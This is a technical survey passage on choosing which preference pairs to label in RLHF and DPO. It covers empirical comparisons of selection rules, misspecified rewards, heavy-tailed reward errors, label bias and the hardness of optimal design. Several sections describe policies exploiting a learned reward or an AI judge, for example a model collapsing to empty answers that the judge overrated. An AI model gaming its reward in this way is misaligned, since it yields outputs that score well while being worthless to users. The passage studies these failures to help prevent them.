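The strongest recent evidence against active selection comes from online DPO, where the model writes new answers throughout training and is updated on each batch of comparisons. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, helpful or good at following instructions. To select actively, they first kept the prompts with the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest predicted margin. AI judges labeled the pairs: a weak reward model (DeBERTa), a stronger one (Skywork), one trained for safety (Beaver) and three sizes of GPT-5. The researchers measured how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's, and how much accuracy changed on seven standard benchmarks.

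Random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model. With the GPT-5 judges, the 7-billion-parameter model won 53% to 58% of comparisons after random selection and 49% to 52% after active selection. Each figure averages only three runs, so many of the individual differences mean little, but there is no sign of a consistent gain from active selection.

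Active selection also took about 20 times as long as random selection, at 181 seconds per cycle of labelling and training compared with 9. This is a serious drawback when a cheap AI judge supplies the labels. It matters much less with human labels, because the extra time is under three minutes per cycle on one GPU, while Gleave and Irving assume a person needs five minutes for a single comparison.

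The exception was Gemma-2B, the model most prone to collapse. On the harmlessness task, random selection lowered its benchmark accuracy by an average of 9.6 points with the Beaver judge and 12.4 with DeBERTa, whereas active selection changed it by less than half a point. The standard deviations under random selection were 15.9 and 14.1 points, so a few runs account for most of the loss. For example, if one run of three lost 28 points and the other two lost almost nothing, the result would match the Beaver figures.

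Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may reduce variance in fragile models, but their other results make this less convincing. Llama-3.2-3B showed the same pattern on harmlessness with the DeBERTa judge, but on instruction following with that judge, active selection lost 9.4 points while random selection gained 1.1. With the Skywork judge, two models lost over 9 points on instruction following under both selection methods. Across all 27 combinations, average losses above 9 points occurred six times with random selection and three times with active. With so few runs, this difference could be due to chance.

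One collapse looks much like the four-answer example. During training against Beaver, Gemma-2B's answers shrank from an average of 206 characters to nothing, while its win rate rose above 70%. None of 16 sampled answers was empty at the start, but all 16 were by step 500. The empty answer was overrated and initially rare, and optimization made it common. However, the judge that overrated it also supplied the labels, so no choice of pairs could have corrected the mistake.

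### Gains from pairing strong answers with weak ones

Melikidze and colleagues found large gains with a much more varied pool. Thirty open-weight models, from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each answered every prompt. A rule picked two of the thirty answers, an LLM judge scored both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the answer with the higher average became the preferred one. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on the resulting dataset with DPO and tested it on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general answer quality. Separately, they trained a reward model on the same dataset and tested it on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

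| Selection rule | Average gain on the four downstream tests | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |

All gains are relative to the base model, on scales from 0 to 1. Melikidze and colleagues count a difference as significant if it is at least 0.008 on the downstream average or 0.02 on RewardBench 2, thresholds they based on the variation between repeated runs. DRTS and DeltaUCB significantly beat random selection on both measures. InfoMax, which selects only for uncertainty, was significantly worse than random downstream and not significantly better on RewardBench 2.

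Double Thompson sampling found good answers, as its theory predicts, but then compared them with each other, which gave DPO little contrast to learn from. DRTS and DeltaUCB also chose good answers but paired them with much weaker ones. The earlier calculation showed that a comparison with a near-certain outcome carries little information for estimating reward differences precisely. But DPO also trains the model to produce the preferred answer more often, so it matters how good that answer is and how clearly the other one is worse.

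A rule that used no labels confirms this. It always paired an answer from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 with one from the 0.6-billion version and assumed the larger model's answer was better. It had the highest downstream gain of any rule, +0.137, but gained only +0.100 on RewardBench 2. So a high downstream score can come from imitating a stronger model, even when the data contains little information about what people prefer.

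The claim of equal results with one-sixth of the data comes from the downstream tests. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB outperformed models trained on 60,000 randomly selected pairs, at least six times as many. The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match those trained on the full dataset without active selection. Both savings are in labels only, since each selected pair requires thirty generated answers. Selecting 10,000 pairs therefore takes 300,000 answers, and the experiments generated and scored answers for the full set of prompts in advance.

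### How much of the gain comes from selection?

New methods usually change several things at once, so a better result doesn't show that the choice of which pairs to label caused it. *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) is an example. It samples eight answers to each question from the model and treats the most common final answer as probably right. If the answers agree well enough, the model usually labels its own pair. GPT-5, with access to the correct solutions, serves as the oracle and labels 300 pairs per round, including pairs from the questions with the least agreement. The model also writes new questions similar to ones it has answered correctly.

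The table shows the accuracy of Llama3-8B after four rounds on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and physics (WebInstruct).

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.6% | 12.1% | 9.6% |
| Entropy | 36.6% | 12.9% | 10.1% |
| Low preference certainty | 37.3% | 11.1% | 14.5% |
| Entropy and certainty combined | 39.4% | 13.1% | 14.9% |
| CoAct, oracle labels only | 36.4% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
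| CoAct, complete | 43.6% | 14.5% | 16.0% |

The complete CoAct method beat random selection on all three tests. Without the self-labelled pairs and the new questions, it roughly matched random selection on MATH and beat it by 1.8 and 3.9 points on the other two. This reduced version did worse than the simple combination of entropy and certainty on all three. Most of CoAct's advantage therefore comes from the extra training data, though active selection also helped somewhat on its own on these tasks.

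How much the selection method matters seems to depend more on the room left for improvement than on the strength of the base model. Xu and colleagues observe that selection matters less when the base model is stronger. On GSM8K, the best and worst methods ended 1.3 points apart for Qwen3-4B, which already solved 88% of the problems, and 9.0 points apart for Llama3-8B. But on WebInstruct, where Qwen3-4B started at 36%, the gap for that model was 9.8 points.

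CoAct uses some of its oracle labels on questions where the model's answers agree but whose internal representations are far from those of questions it has answered correctly before. Between 83% and 87% of the agreed answers to these questions were wrong. Labeling these questions therefore finds overrated answers that the model gives confidently, which a rule based on disagreement would miss.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, claims the largest saving in labels. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the pair with the highest variance across 100 small reward networks was sent for labeling. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. However, ordinary RLHF collected all its labels on answers from the starting model, while the new method kept collecting them on answers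 from the latest one. The fairer comparison is with a version that also trained online but picked two of the 16 answers at random. Variance-based selection beat this version too, but its saving was less than tenfold. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million labels by extrapolating their fitted curves well past the data. The same simulated rater supplied the labels and scored the results.

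*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) includes the control that best isolates the effect of selection. In AERO, each member of an ensemble votes for the best of 20 answers to a prompt. Prompts with split votes go to the oracle, and the ensemble labels the rest. The control sent the same share of prompts to the oracle but chose them at random, with everything else unchanged. AERO's average win rate was higher at every label budget, and it beat the control in all three pairs of runs. If the two methods were equally good, AERO would still win all three pairs one time in eight. The test used a model with one billion parameters, and the oracle was a reward model that gave noise-free labels, so the results don't show how well the rule works when human labellers disagree.

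### Why the results differ

The candidate pool limits what any selection rule can achieve. Oh and colleagues chose among answers from one small model, whose answers may not have differed much, while Melikidze and colleagues chose among answers from thirty very different models. Pool size also sets a limit. In the four-answer example, a random pair of answers from the current model includes C about 2% of the time, and a pool of 16 includes it 15% of the time, so even a rule that always picked C when it appeared would label it only about 7.5 times as often as random selection. In general, choosing two answers from a pool of m raises the share of labels on a rare answer by a factor of at most m/2. An answer with a probability of one in a million is therefore still very unlikely to be labeled unless something makes it more common, such as optimization or a second model that searches for answers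 likely to expose errors, as in the work of Formenti and colleagues.

Oh and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both trace their certainty rule to *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, but they apply different rules. Oh and colleagues choose the pairs with the largest predicted margin, while Xu and colleagues choose those with the least certain outcome, so their results don't contradict each other. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule, which beat random selection with fixed features, differs from both because it skips pairs whose order is already clear.

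Training methods also respond differently to the same data. DPO gained the most from large quality gaps. For reward models, random selection was a strong choice, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to the diversity of random samples. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, random selection also did well once the dataset was large, and the rule that paired the two Qwen models lost much of its advantage.

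Finally, the evaluations measure different things. RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model ranks a fixed set of answers correctly, while accuracy in mathematics measures a skill. A win rate depends on the judge's preferences, and if the judge also supplied the labels, a policy can score well by exploiting the judge's mistakes. So far, the best-supported way to improve average performance with few labels is to pair strong answers with weak ones from a varied pool.

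### Why benchmark averages can't test a regret bound

A benchmark tests one reward and averages over many prompts, so it can miss the failures that a worst-case guarantee rules out. If a policy gave a worthless answer to one prompt in 200, its regret on those prompts could be maximal, but its average score on a scale from 0 to 1 would fall by at most 0.005. That is less than the 0.008 that Melikidze and colleagues require for a significant difference.

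Benchmarks also measure improvement over a base model, and a selection rule can improve the model a lot but still leave large regret. Using only a few runs makes the problem worse because rare failures are easy to miss. If training collapses one time in ten, there is a 73% chance that none of three runs will collapse.

The strength of optimization matters as well. Suppose good answers are worth 1 and the reward model scores them correctly, but gives a score of 2 to a worthless answer that the starting model produces one time in a thousand. With β = 4, the trained model gives the worthless answer 5% of the time. With β = 10, it does so 96% of the time. Testing only up to β = 4 would therefore show a regret of 0.05, even though regret reaches 0.96 at β = 10.

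### An experiment that would

A direct test would plant a few worthless answers that have low probability under the starting model and inflated scores from the initial reward model. The experimenter would write a true reward and a finite list of answers for each prompt, so that the best policy is known. The number, rarity and scores of the planted answers should vary between runs, and the selection rules must not have access to any of this information. The simulations of the envelope distribution already share much of this design, but they compare sources of outputs, not the selection rules above.

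Every method then gets the same number of labels and generated answers. The methods should include random pairs, disagreement, entropy, predicted margins, Thompson sampling, large gaps, a G-optimal design and labels on the optimized model's own outputs. Two useful controls come from a protocol in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026). One performs the same amount of optimization on untargeted prompts. The other uses prompts with the same initial scores as the selected ones, but not chosen for disagreement, to check whether any gain comes merely from training on harder examples. The final evaluation uses separate data.

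If the same worthless answer has a probability of one in a thousand, 200 random pairs from the starting model miss it 67% of the time. A rule that draws pools of 16 and always labels the worthless answer when it appears misses it 4% of the time. A disagreement rule gets this benefit only if the ensemble disagrees about that answer. If every member scores it at 2, a gap rule should do much better, because it selects the answer with the highest predicted reward, which would be the overrated one. The experiment should therefore include both errors that the whole ensemble shares and errors that only some members make.

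After labelling, the experimenter refits the reward and computes the optimized policy exactly, which is possible because the list of answers is finite. Otherwise, an error in the reward could go unnoticed because the policy was poorly trained. The calculation should cover a range of β, up to values at which the policy almost always gives the answer with the highest learned reward. The experimenter should report the average true regret and its largest values over planted answers and random seeds. It takes 59 independent runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a method exceeds its regret bound in fewer than 5% of runs.

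## What if the reward model or the human answers are wrong?

In an experiment with planted answers, the experimenter writes the true reward and can make sure the reward model is able to represent it. A developer who collects labels from real people has to assume this. The guarantees for optimal designs require that some reward in the chosen class equals the true one, and that people's answers follow the assumed model, such as Bradley-Terry. A reward class that doesn't contain the true reward is *misspecified*. Optimal designs are bad at revealing misspecification because they may put all their labels on a few distinct candidates.

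### A perfect fit to the wrong model

Suppose a reward model scores answers only by their length x, which runs from 0 to 1, and assumes the reward is linear in x. The features are (1, x), so d = 2. The G-optimal design puts half the labels on the shortest answers and half on the longest, because labels at the two extremes determine a line most precisely. But suppose people prefer medium-length answers, and the true reward is 4x(1 − x), which is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle. The labels average 0 at both ends, so the fitted line is flat at 0. This line fits the labels as well as the noise allows, but it underrates a medium-length answer by 1.

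The estimate is most wrong for medium-length answers, but the variance factor makes it look most reliable there. The factor is 1 in the middle and 2 at the ends, so with 100 labels and σ = 1, the standard error for a medium-length answer is 0.10.

A few labels in the middle would reveal the curve. But if two answers have the same feature vector, the reward model gives them the same score, however many labels we collect. Suppose E and F are two such answers, with true rewards of 1 and 0. They could be clinical notes of the same length and tone, where F includes an invented blood pressure reading. If every label is on E, both score 1. If the labels are split evenly, both score 0.5, so optimizing the score still doesn't favor E. Pessimism doesn't help either, because a label on E reduces the estimated uncertainty about F by just as much.

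### How a small error grows with the number of features

E and F are an extreme case. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, study linear rewards that are slightly wrong everywhere. The true reward of candidate a is

r(a) = θᵀφ(a) + m(a)

where the misfit m(a) is never larger than ε in absolute value. To isolate its effect, suppose that the labels follow ρ and contain no noise. Least squares then gives

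θ̂ − θ = V(ρ)⁻¹ Σ ρ(a) · m(a) · φ(a)

For any candidate b, the resulting error in θ̂ᵀφ(b) is at most

ε · Σ ρ(a) · |φ(b)ᵀV(ρ)⁻¹φ(a)| ≤ ε · √(Σ ρ(a) · (φ(b)ᵀV(ρ)⁻¹φ(a))²) = ε · √(φ(b)ᵀV(ρ)⁻¹φ(b))

The inequality holds because an average of absolute values is at most the square root of the average of their squares. The equality holds because the average of φφᵀ under ρ is V(ρ), which cancels one of the two inverses. Under a G-optimal design, the right-hand side is at most ε√d. The misfit at b itself adds at most ε, so every predicted reward is within ε(1 + √d) of the truth, and regret is at most 2ε(1 + √d).

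The error can get this large. Suppose there are 100 basic answers, each with its own feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, and one combined answer whose 100 features all equal 0.1. Labelling the basic answers equally often is G-optimal. If each basic answer is worth 0.01 more than the linear model allows, every fitted weight is 0.01 too high. The prediction for the combined answer is then too high by 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1, which is ε√d. The model fits the labelled answers perfectly, so testing it on more labels of the same kind would not reveal the error.

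Labelling the combined answer would expose this particular error, but Lattimore and colleagues prove that no choice of a few labels works in general. With many features, there is room for an enormous number of answers whose feature vectors are almost perpendicular to each other. Suppose that one of them is worth δ and the rest are worth nothing. Weights that point towards the good answer score it correctly and give all the others nearly 0. Any of the answers could therefore be the good one without the misfit exceeding ε, and finding a worthless answer says almost nothing about the others. For some sets of features, any method that guarantees a regret below δ needs at least

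½ · exp((d − 1)/8 · (ε/δ)²)

labels on average for some true reward, even without noise. They also prove that about 4d · log log d + 16 labels are always enough if δ is above 2ε(1 + √(2d)). The table applies both results to d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01.

| Regret to guarantee | Noise-free labels |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | at least 18 trillion for some features |
| 0.03 | at least 530,000 for some features |
| 0.05 | at least 74 for some features |
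| 0.92 | about 7,700 are always enough |

On a scale from 0 to 1, a regret bound of 0.92 guarantees very little. To get a bound of 0.1 from the same formula, the linear model must be accurate to about 0.001 on every answer. For long tasks, if linear features approximate the long-run values of all policies to within ε, the bound grows by a further factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for γ = 0.99. Lattimore and colleagues believe that this factor is unavoidable.

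### When only the average error is small

A developer rarely knows the largest error of a reward class, but held-out labels give some idea of the average. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, prove what a small average can and can't guarantee. Let ε_avg be the average squared error of the best reward in the class, measured under the labelling distribution. Let C be a coverage limit: for every policy that gives one fixed answer per prompt, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the chance of labelling that answer is at most C. Then for any learning method there are problems with an expected regret of at least

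(1/48) · (√(C · ε_avg) + R · √(C · log₂|F| / n))

where R is the largest reward, |F| the number of rewards in the class and n the number of labels. (The theorem requires n to be at least C · log₂|F| and ε_avg to be at most R²/(32C).) More labels shrink the sampling term on the right but leave √(C · ε_avg) unchanged. With C = 100 and a root-mean-square error of 0.01, that term is 0.1 before the division by 48.

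The proof repeats the problem of E and F across many prompts. On half of the prompts, every reward in the class scores two answers equally although one is slightly better, and which one is better varies from prompt to prompt. The number of such prompts grows with n, so no prompt gets enough labels to show which answer is better. The theorem therefore gives a limit for each label budget, but it doesn't rule out success on one fixed problem with unlimited labels.

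This bound looks different from ε√d because ε_avg is an average and ε is a maximum. In the problems that Lee and colleagues construct, all of the misfit falls on rare answers with a total probability of 1/(2C), so the largest error is √(2C · ε_avg), and the bound is proportional to it. C measures how large the error on some answers can be when the average is small, whereas √d measures how much a linear fit can magnify an error that is small everywhere.

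### Errors that cancel in comparisons

One kind of misfit, an error that depends only on the prompt, is easy to remove when people give numerical scores. A developer can fit the reward to the differences between scores for the same prompt instead of to the scores themselves, and the error cancels.

Lee and colleagues show how much this can matter with two equally common prompts and two answers. The first answer is better by 0.125 on both prompts, but both answers score an extra 0.75 on prompt 1. In the data, 75% of the answers to prompt 1 are the second answer, and 75% of those to prompt 2 are the first, so the second answer averages 0.56 across prompts and the first averages 0.31. If the reward class ignores the prompt, fitting the scores can favour the second answer everywhere, which gives a regret of 0.125, and collecting more prompts makes this outcome more certain. Fitting the differences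 between answers to the same prompt gives zero regret as soon as the data contain both answers to one prompt.

Fitting score differences also discards information. In simulations with a correct model and few useful comparisons within a prompt, fitting the scores directly gave lower regret. Lee and colleagues then trained linear reward models on the internal representations of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using each of three existing reward models as the true reward. With at least 64 labelled answers to each of 800 prompts, fitting differences gave significantly lower regret than fitting scores for all three. At 512 answers per prompt, which requires about 410,000 labels, the reductions were 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%.

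Human comparisons are protected in the same way, because a Bradley-Terry label depends only on the difference between two rewards. Neither approach helps with E and F, because the error in those cases depends on the answer.

### When people follow a different rule

Comparisons protect against prompt-only errors if people choose the way the model assumes. When people compare clips of action sequences, the usual assumption is that they prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, contrast this with a model in which people prefer the clip whose decisions are closer to optimal.

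The test task is a driving game in which the driver loses 1 point per move, and gains 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching the goal. Suppose one clip shows a step away from the goal that picks up a coin, for a total of 0, and another shows a step towards the goal, for a total of −1. The detour is worse by 1 in the long run because it adds two moves for one coin. The step towards the goal will be preferred by 27% of people if they compare the clips' point totals, but by 73% if they compare how good the decisions were. A developer who assumes people compare totals when they actually compare decisions will learn the wrong reward, and more labels will make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

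Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people choose instead of changing the model. Participants learned the game's true rewards and then compared pairs of paths, usually 50 each. The table shows whether their choices moved significantly closer to the intended rule than those of a control group.

| What changed | People per group | Towards total reward | Towards better decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
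| The screen showed each path's total, or its shortfall from optimal play | 39 to 43 | yes (p < 0.01) | yes (p < 0.01) |
| Participants learned and practised the rule | 10 | yes (p < 0.01) | yes (p < 0.01) |
| They practised in one game, then compared paths in another | 10 | yes (p < 0.01) | no |
| Only the question changed | 9 | yes, slightly (p < 0.05) | no |

The wording of the question clearly affects people's answers, but the effect is hard to predict. In the last experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the game with random teleports, a third wording was meant to make people judge expected outcomes. It didn't significantly move their choices in that direction, but it did move them significantly towards the better-decisions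 model.

The rewards learned from the changed labels usually led to near-optimal policies more often. An exception was the group that practised judging totals. Their labels fit the assumed model better, but the rewards learned from them were worse.

The groups were small, and the statistical tests compared individual labels instead of people, so the p-values may be too small. Participants also knew the true reward, which real labellers must infer. In the two-game experiment, the control group's choices fit the better-decisions model more closely than the trained group's choices fit the total-reward model, so changing the assumed model may be easier than retraining people. For single answers from a language model, the two rules largely coincide, so the choice between them matters mostly for longer tasks.

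### Noise shrinks with more labels, but bias does not

Suppose individual scores vary with a standard deviation of 1, and people overrate confident-sounding answers by 0.2 on average. With 25 labels on such an answer, the standard error of the average score is 0.2, as large as the bias. With 2,500 labels, the standard error falls to 0.02, but the bias is still 0.2. More labels don't remove bias from comparisons either. If 60% of people prefer a flattering answer to a better one, the majority of 101 labels favors the flattering answer 98% of the time.

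Even random mistakes bias the estimated rewards if the reward model doesn't account for them. Suppose people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, but the developer fits a plain Bradley-Terry model. For a single pair of answers with unlimited labels, a true reward difference of 1 is estimated as 0.89, and a difference of 5 as 2.8. The estimates keep the right order, but the worst answers look much less bad than they are. A policy that is slightly better on most prompts and terrible on a few may then look better than it should.

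Optimization amplifies systematic error. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the learned reward as α times the true quality plus 1 − α times a spurious term. Even with α = 0.8, a worse answer gets the higher score if its spurious advantage is more than four times its true disadvantage. Optimization then makes the worse answer more common relative to the better one.

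### When the reward errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty, which is supposed to limit such damage, can fail completely if the errors in the learned reward have a *heavy tail*. Errors have a heavy tail if the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential, i.e. for every c > 0, that probability multiplied by exp(ct) goes to infinity as t grows.

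To see why, suppose that the starting model's outputs score above t with probability 1/t³. If a new policy raises that probability to 1/t, its average score rises by at least about 1, because one in every t outputs now scores above t. The KL divergence is roughly (1/t) · log(t²), which is about 0.013 for t = 1,000 and 0.00003 for t = 1,000,000. Larger shifts of this kind can produce any average score with almost no KL divergence. If the tail were exponential, with probability exp(−t), the same increase in average score would require a KL divergence of about 1 however large t was.

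If true reward has a light tail, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the starting model can gain very little true reward. So the average learned reward can grow without limit while the policy is no better than the starting model. The theorem proves that such policies exist, not that training will find them. They cannot exist if the learned reward is bounded, which it is for texts of limited length because they have only finitely many possible scores. The result therefore matters in practice only if the distribution of scores behaves like a heavy tail over a wide range.

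Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy-tailed rewards in two open reward models. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B, gave to 16,000 outputs of a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13 and raised the average score by only about 0.02. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise reports that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so its test of another penalty required artificial heavy-tailed rewards.

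Optimizing a learned reward can fail even when its error has light tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true reward without limit if the error and the true reward are independent and both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper bound. The independence assumption is doubtful, and their counterexample shows what can happen without it. True quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the learned reward is exact for very good and very bad answers but has a normal error with variance 4 for mediocre ones. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre answers with large positive errors, so selecting ever higher scores gives average quality.

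### Partial remedies and what they cost

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a KL penalty limits the damage from a wrong reward but doesn't correct the reward, and that some recent large training runs have dropped the penalty. Clipping the reward to a fixed range prevents the heavy-tail failure but can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system that would receive no extra penalty for losses beyond the limit, however large.

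Finding out where the reward is wrong takes labels that an optimal design would not collect. One way to get them is to spend 10% of the budget on randomly chosen candidates. The other 90% still follows the design, so the total budget only has to grow by 11% to preserve the design's guarantee. In the answer-length example, these random labels would reveal the missing curve, but they are much less likely to catch a rare error.

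Repeated labels on the same answer show how much people disagree. If the average labels still differ from the fitted reward by more than this disagreement can explain, the reward model is wrong. But with a fixed number of labels, collecting five per answer covers only a fifth as many distinct answers, and repetition can't reveal a bias that everyone shares.

The reward model can distinguish E from F only with richer features, which reduce ε but increase d. Going from 100 to 400 features doubles √d, so the bound ε√d improves only if ε falls by more than half. The number of labels needed to cover all policies, which grows like d², rises about sixteenfold.

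An audit does not use the reward model. People score a random sample of the optimized policy's outputs, and the average score estimates the policy's true value. With σ = 1, 400 labels give a standard error of 0.05, regardless of the number of features. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) supports labeling these outputs, because it finds that errors among high-reward answers matter most under a KL penalty. It also finds that a policy can look acceptable at a small KL divergence and then collapse as the divergence grows, so the audit has to sample from the policy that the developer will deploy.

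Audits also have drawbacks. Each retrained policy needs a new audit, and a small sample can miss rare failures. An audit measures a policy's value, but calculating its regret also requires the value of the best policy, which nobody knows. And if the auditors share the labellers' preference for flattering answers, they will overrate the policy for the same reason the reward model did.

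## Which parts of the problem are computationally hard?

A computer may take too long to find the best labels to collect or to check a regret bound, even if the reward class is right and people answer as the model assumes. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would also yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, such as filling in a sudoku of any size. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP), so they expect every method for an NP-hard problem to be impractically slow on some inputs.

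A problem with many options isn't necessarily NP-hard. Four actions in each of 20 states allow about 10¹² policies, yet a computer can find the best one for a known reward almost instantly. Difficulty usually depends on whether the objective has a single peak. If it does, every uphill step leads towards the best option. Concave functions have this property on convex sets. The logarithm of the determinant is concave in ρ, which is why Frank-Wolfe finds near-optimal designs quickly.

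### Choosing a whole number of labels

Frank-Wolfe may assign 1.3 labels to an answer, but people can only give whole labels. Exact D-optimal design chooses whole numbers of labels, adding up to n, that maximize the determinant of Σ φφᵀ. *A Local Search Framework for Experimental Design* (2020) reports that this problem is NP-hard, as are the A-optimal version and the E-optimal version, which minimizes the variance in the least certain direction. For each version, there is a fixed percentage such that no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within that percentage of the optimum, unless P = NP. Exact G-optimal design is also NP-hard, according to *Bandit Pareto Set Identification in a Multi-Output Linear Model* (2025).

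The usual approach is to round the fractional design, but rounding by random sampling works poorly when there are few labels. If ten answers each have their own feature and there are ten labels, random draws miss at least one answer 99.96% of the time, leaving its reward unknown.

In *Experimental Design Using Interlacing Polynomials*, Lau, Wang and Zhou (2024) pick the labels one at a time instead. The eigenvalues of a design matrix are the roots of its characteristic polynomial. Before each pick, their method averages this polynomial over all the ways random draws could complete the design. They prove that there is always a next label that does not lower the smallest root of the average, and the method picks such a label. After n picks, the design is complete, so the smallest root is the smallest eigenvalue of its matrix. Similar rules work for the other two criteria.

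The table shows how much worse the rounded design can be than the best fractional one with ten features.

| Labels | D-optimal | A-optimal | E-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 10 | 380 |
| 20 | 1.31 | 1.82 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.22 |

All three criteria measure variance, which is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a factor of 1.05 is like losing about 5% of the labels. The last column also applies to G-optimal designs, because the E-optimal method limits the increase in variance in every direction. With 1,000 labels, rounding a G-optimal design therefore increases each candidate's standard error by at most 10%.

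These guarantees don't contradict the hardness results, because the hard cases have barely more labels than features. *A column generation approach to exact experimental design* (2025) makes the same point about a much simpler method, which swaps one label for another as long as each swap increases the determinant. For a developer with ten features and a thousand labels, the requirement that label counts be whole numbers is a minor problem.

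The problem becomes much harder with quotas, where the developer must collect exactly one label from each of several groups, such as one comparison per prompt. Bansal and Xu (2026) prove in *Hardness of A/E-Design under Partition Constraints* that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a reasonable approximation to the A- or E-optimal design under quotas. Fast methods do exist for D-optimal design with quotas, and their worst-case loss depends only on the number of features.

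Bansal and Xu's proof starts from an NP-hard problem, which is to choose triples from a given list so that together they contain every element exactly once. Each triple becomes a group of two candidates, and labelling the second candidate corresponds to choosing the triple. The candidates are constructed so that estimating the reward in a direction h means adding up labels with fixed weights. If the chosen triples solve the problem, no weight is larger than R, which can be arbitrarily large. If they don't, some weight is at least R². The variance is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. With ten triples and R = 1,000, that sum is about 10⁷ in the first case and at least 10¹² in the second, so even a very rough approximation of the variance would be enough to tell whether the problem has a solution.

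Since the whole gap lies in one direction, quotas can make it computationally hard to choose which labels to collect, even for comparing two policies fixed in advance. Fractional quotas avoid this difficulty because the problem stays convex. Bansal and Xu also cite positive results for a fixed number of features and for lists in which no single candidate has much influence.

### Finding the most uncertain policy

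The value of a policy is a linear function of its visit distribution. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the visit distributions of all policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners come from deterministic policies. With 20 states and four actions, the polytope has only 60 dimensions. Finding the best policy is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

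REGIME, the algorithm of Zhan and colleagues, has to find the two policies whose difference is most uncertain. That uncertainty is a convex function of the policies' visit distributions, and maximizing a convex function is hard because many corners of the feasible set can be local peaks. For instance, uncertainty may fall and then rise again between two policies, making both local peaks, and an uphill search then stops at the closer one even if the other is higher.

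Finding the policy with the largest uncertainty can be NP-hard even for simple tasks. In one example, an agent passes through 20 states in a fixed order and goes left or right in each. Feature i is +1 if it goes left in state i and −1 if it goes right, so a deterministic policy is a list x of 20 signs. For a single policy, the uncertainty is xᵀGx, where G is the inverse of the design matrix. If G can be the inverse of any design matrix, then maximizing xᵀGx as the number of states grows includes max-cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them.

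An approximate search for the most uncertain candidate may be good enough. If the search always finds a candidate with at least a fraction α of the largest variance factor, Frank-Wolfe can continue until the factor it finds is close to d. The largest factor is then at most about d/α, so the design needs at most 1/α times as many labels as an optimal one.

*Computing Experiment-Constrained D-Optimal Designs* (Pillai, Ponte and colleagues, 2024) studies candidates that are combinations of many factors. If each factor has two levels and the features are just the factors, a known method achieves α = 2/π, or about 0.64, which means at most 57% more labels. If the features also include some products of two factors, the paper proves that achieving any α above one half is NP-hard. The proof encodes a list of equations, each requiring the sum of three bits to be odd or to be even, so that a candidate's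 score equals the number of equations it satisfies. The theorem doesn't rule out an α of exactly one half, which would only double the number of labels.

The guarantee is much weaker when an approximate search chooses whole labels by swapping them one at a time. With ten features and α = 2/π, the bound guarantees at most as much information as about 17 optimally placed labels would give, however many labels people provide. In practice, Pillai and colleagues search with integer programming software, and their method outperformed JMP, a commercial statistics package.

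In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020), the agent sees only one score for each trajectory. The first algorithm maximizes estimated value plus an uncertainty bonus, which dynamic programming can't do because the bonus isn't a sum over steps. A second algorithm adds random noise to the estimated reward and then plans as usual, as Schlaginhaufen and colleagues later did for comparisons. Its regret bound is larger by a factor of the square root of the number of state-action pairs. For 20 states and four actions, that factor is about 9, so the same bound on average regret requires about 80 times as many episodes.

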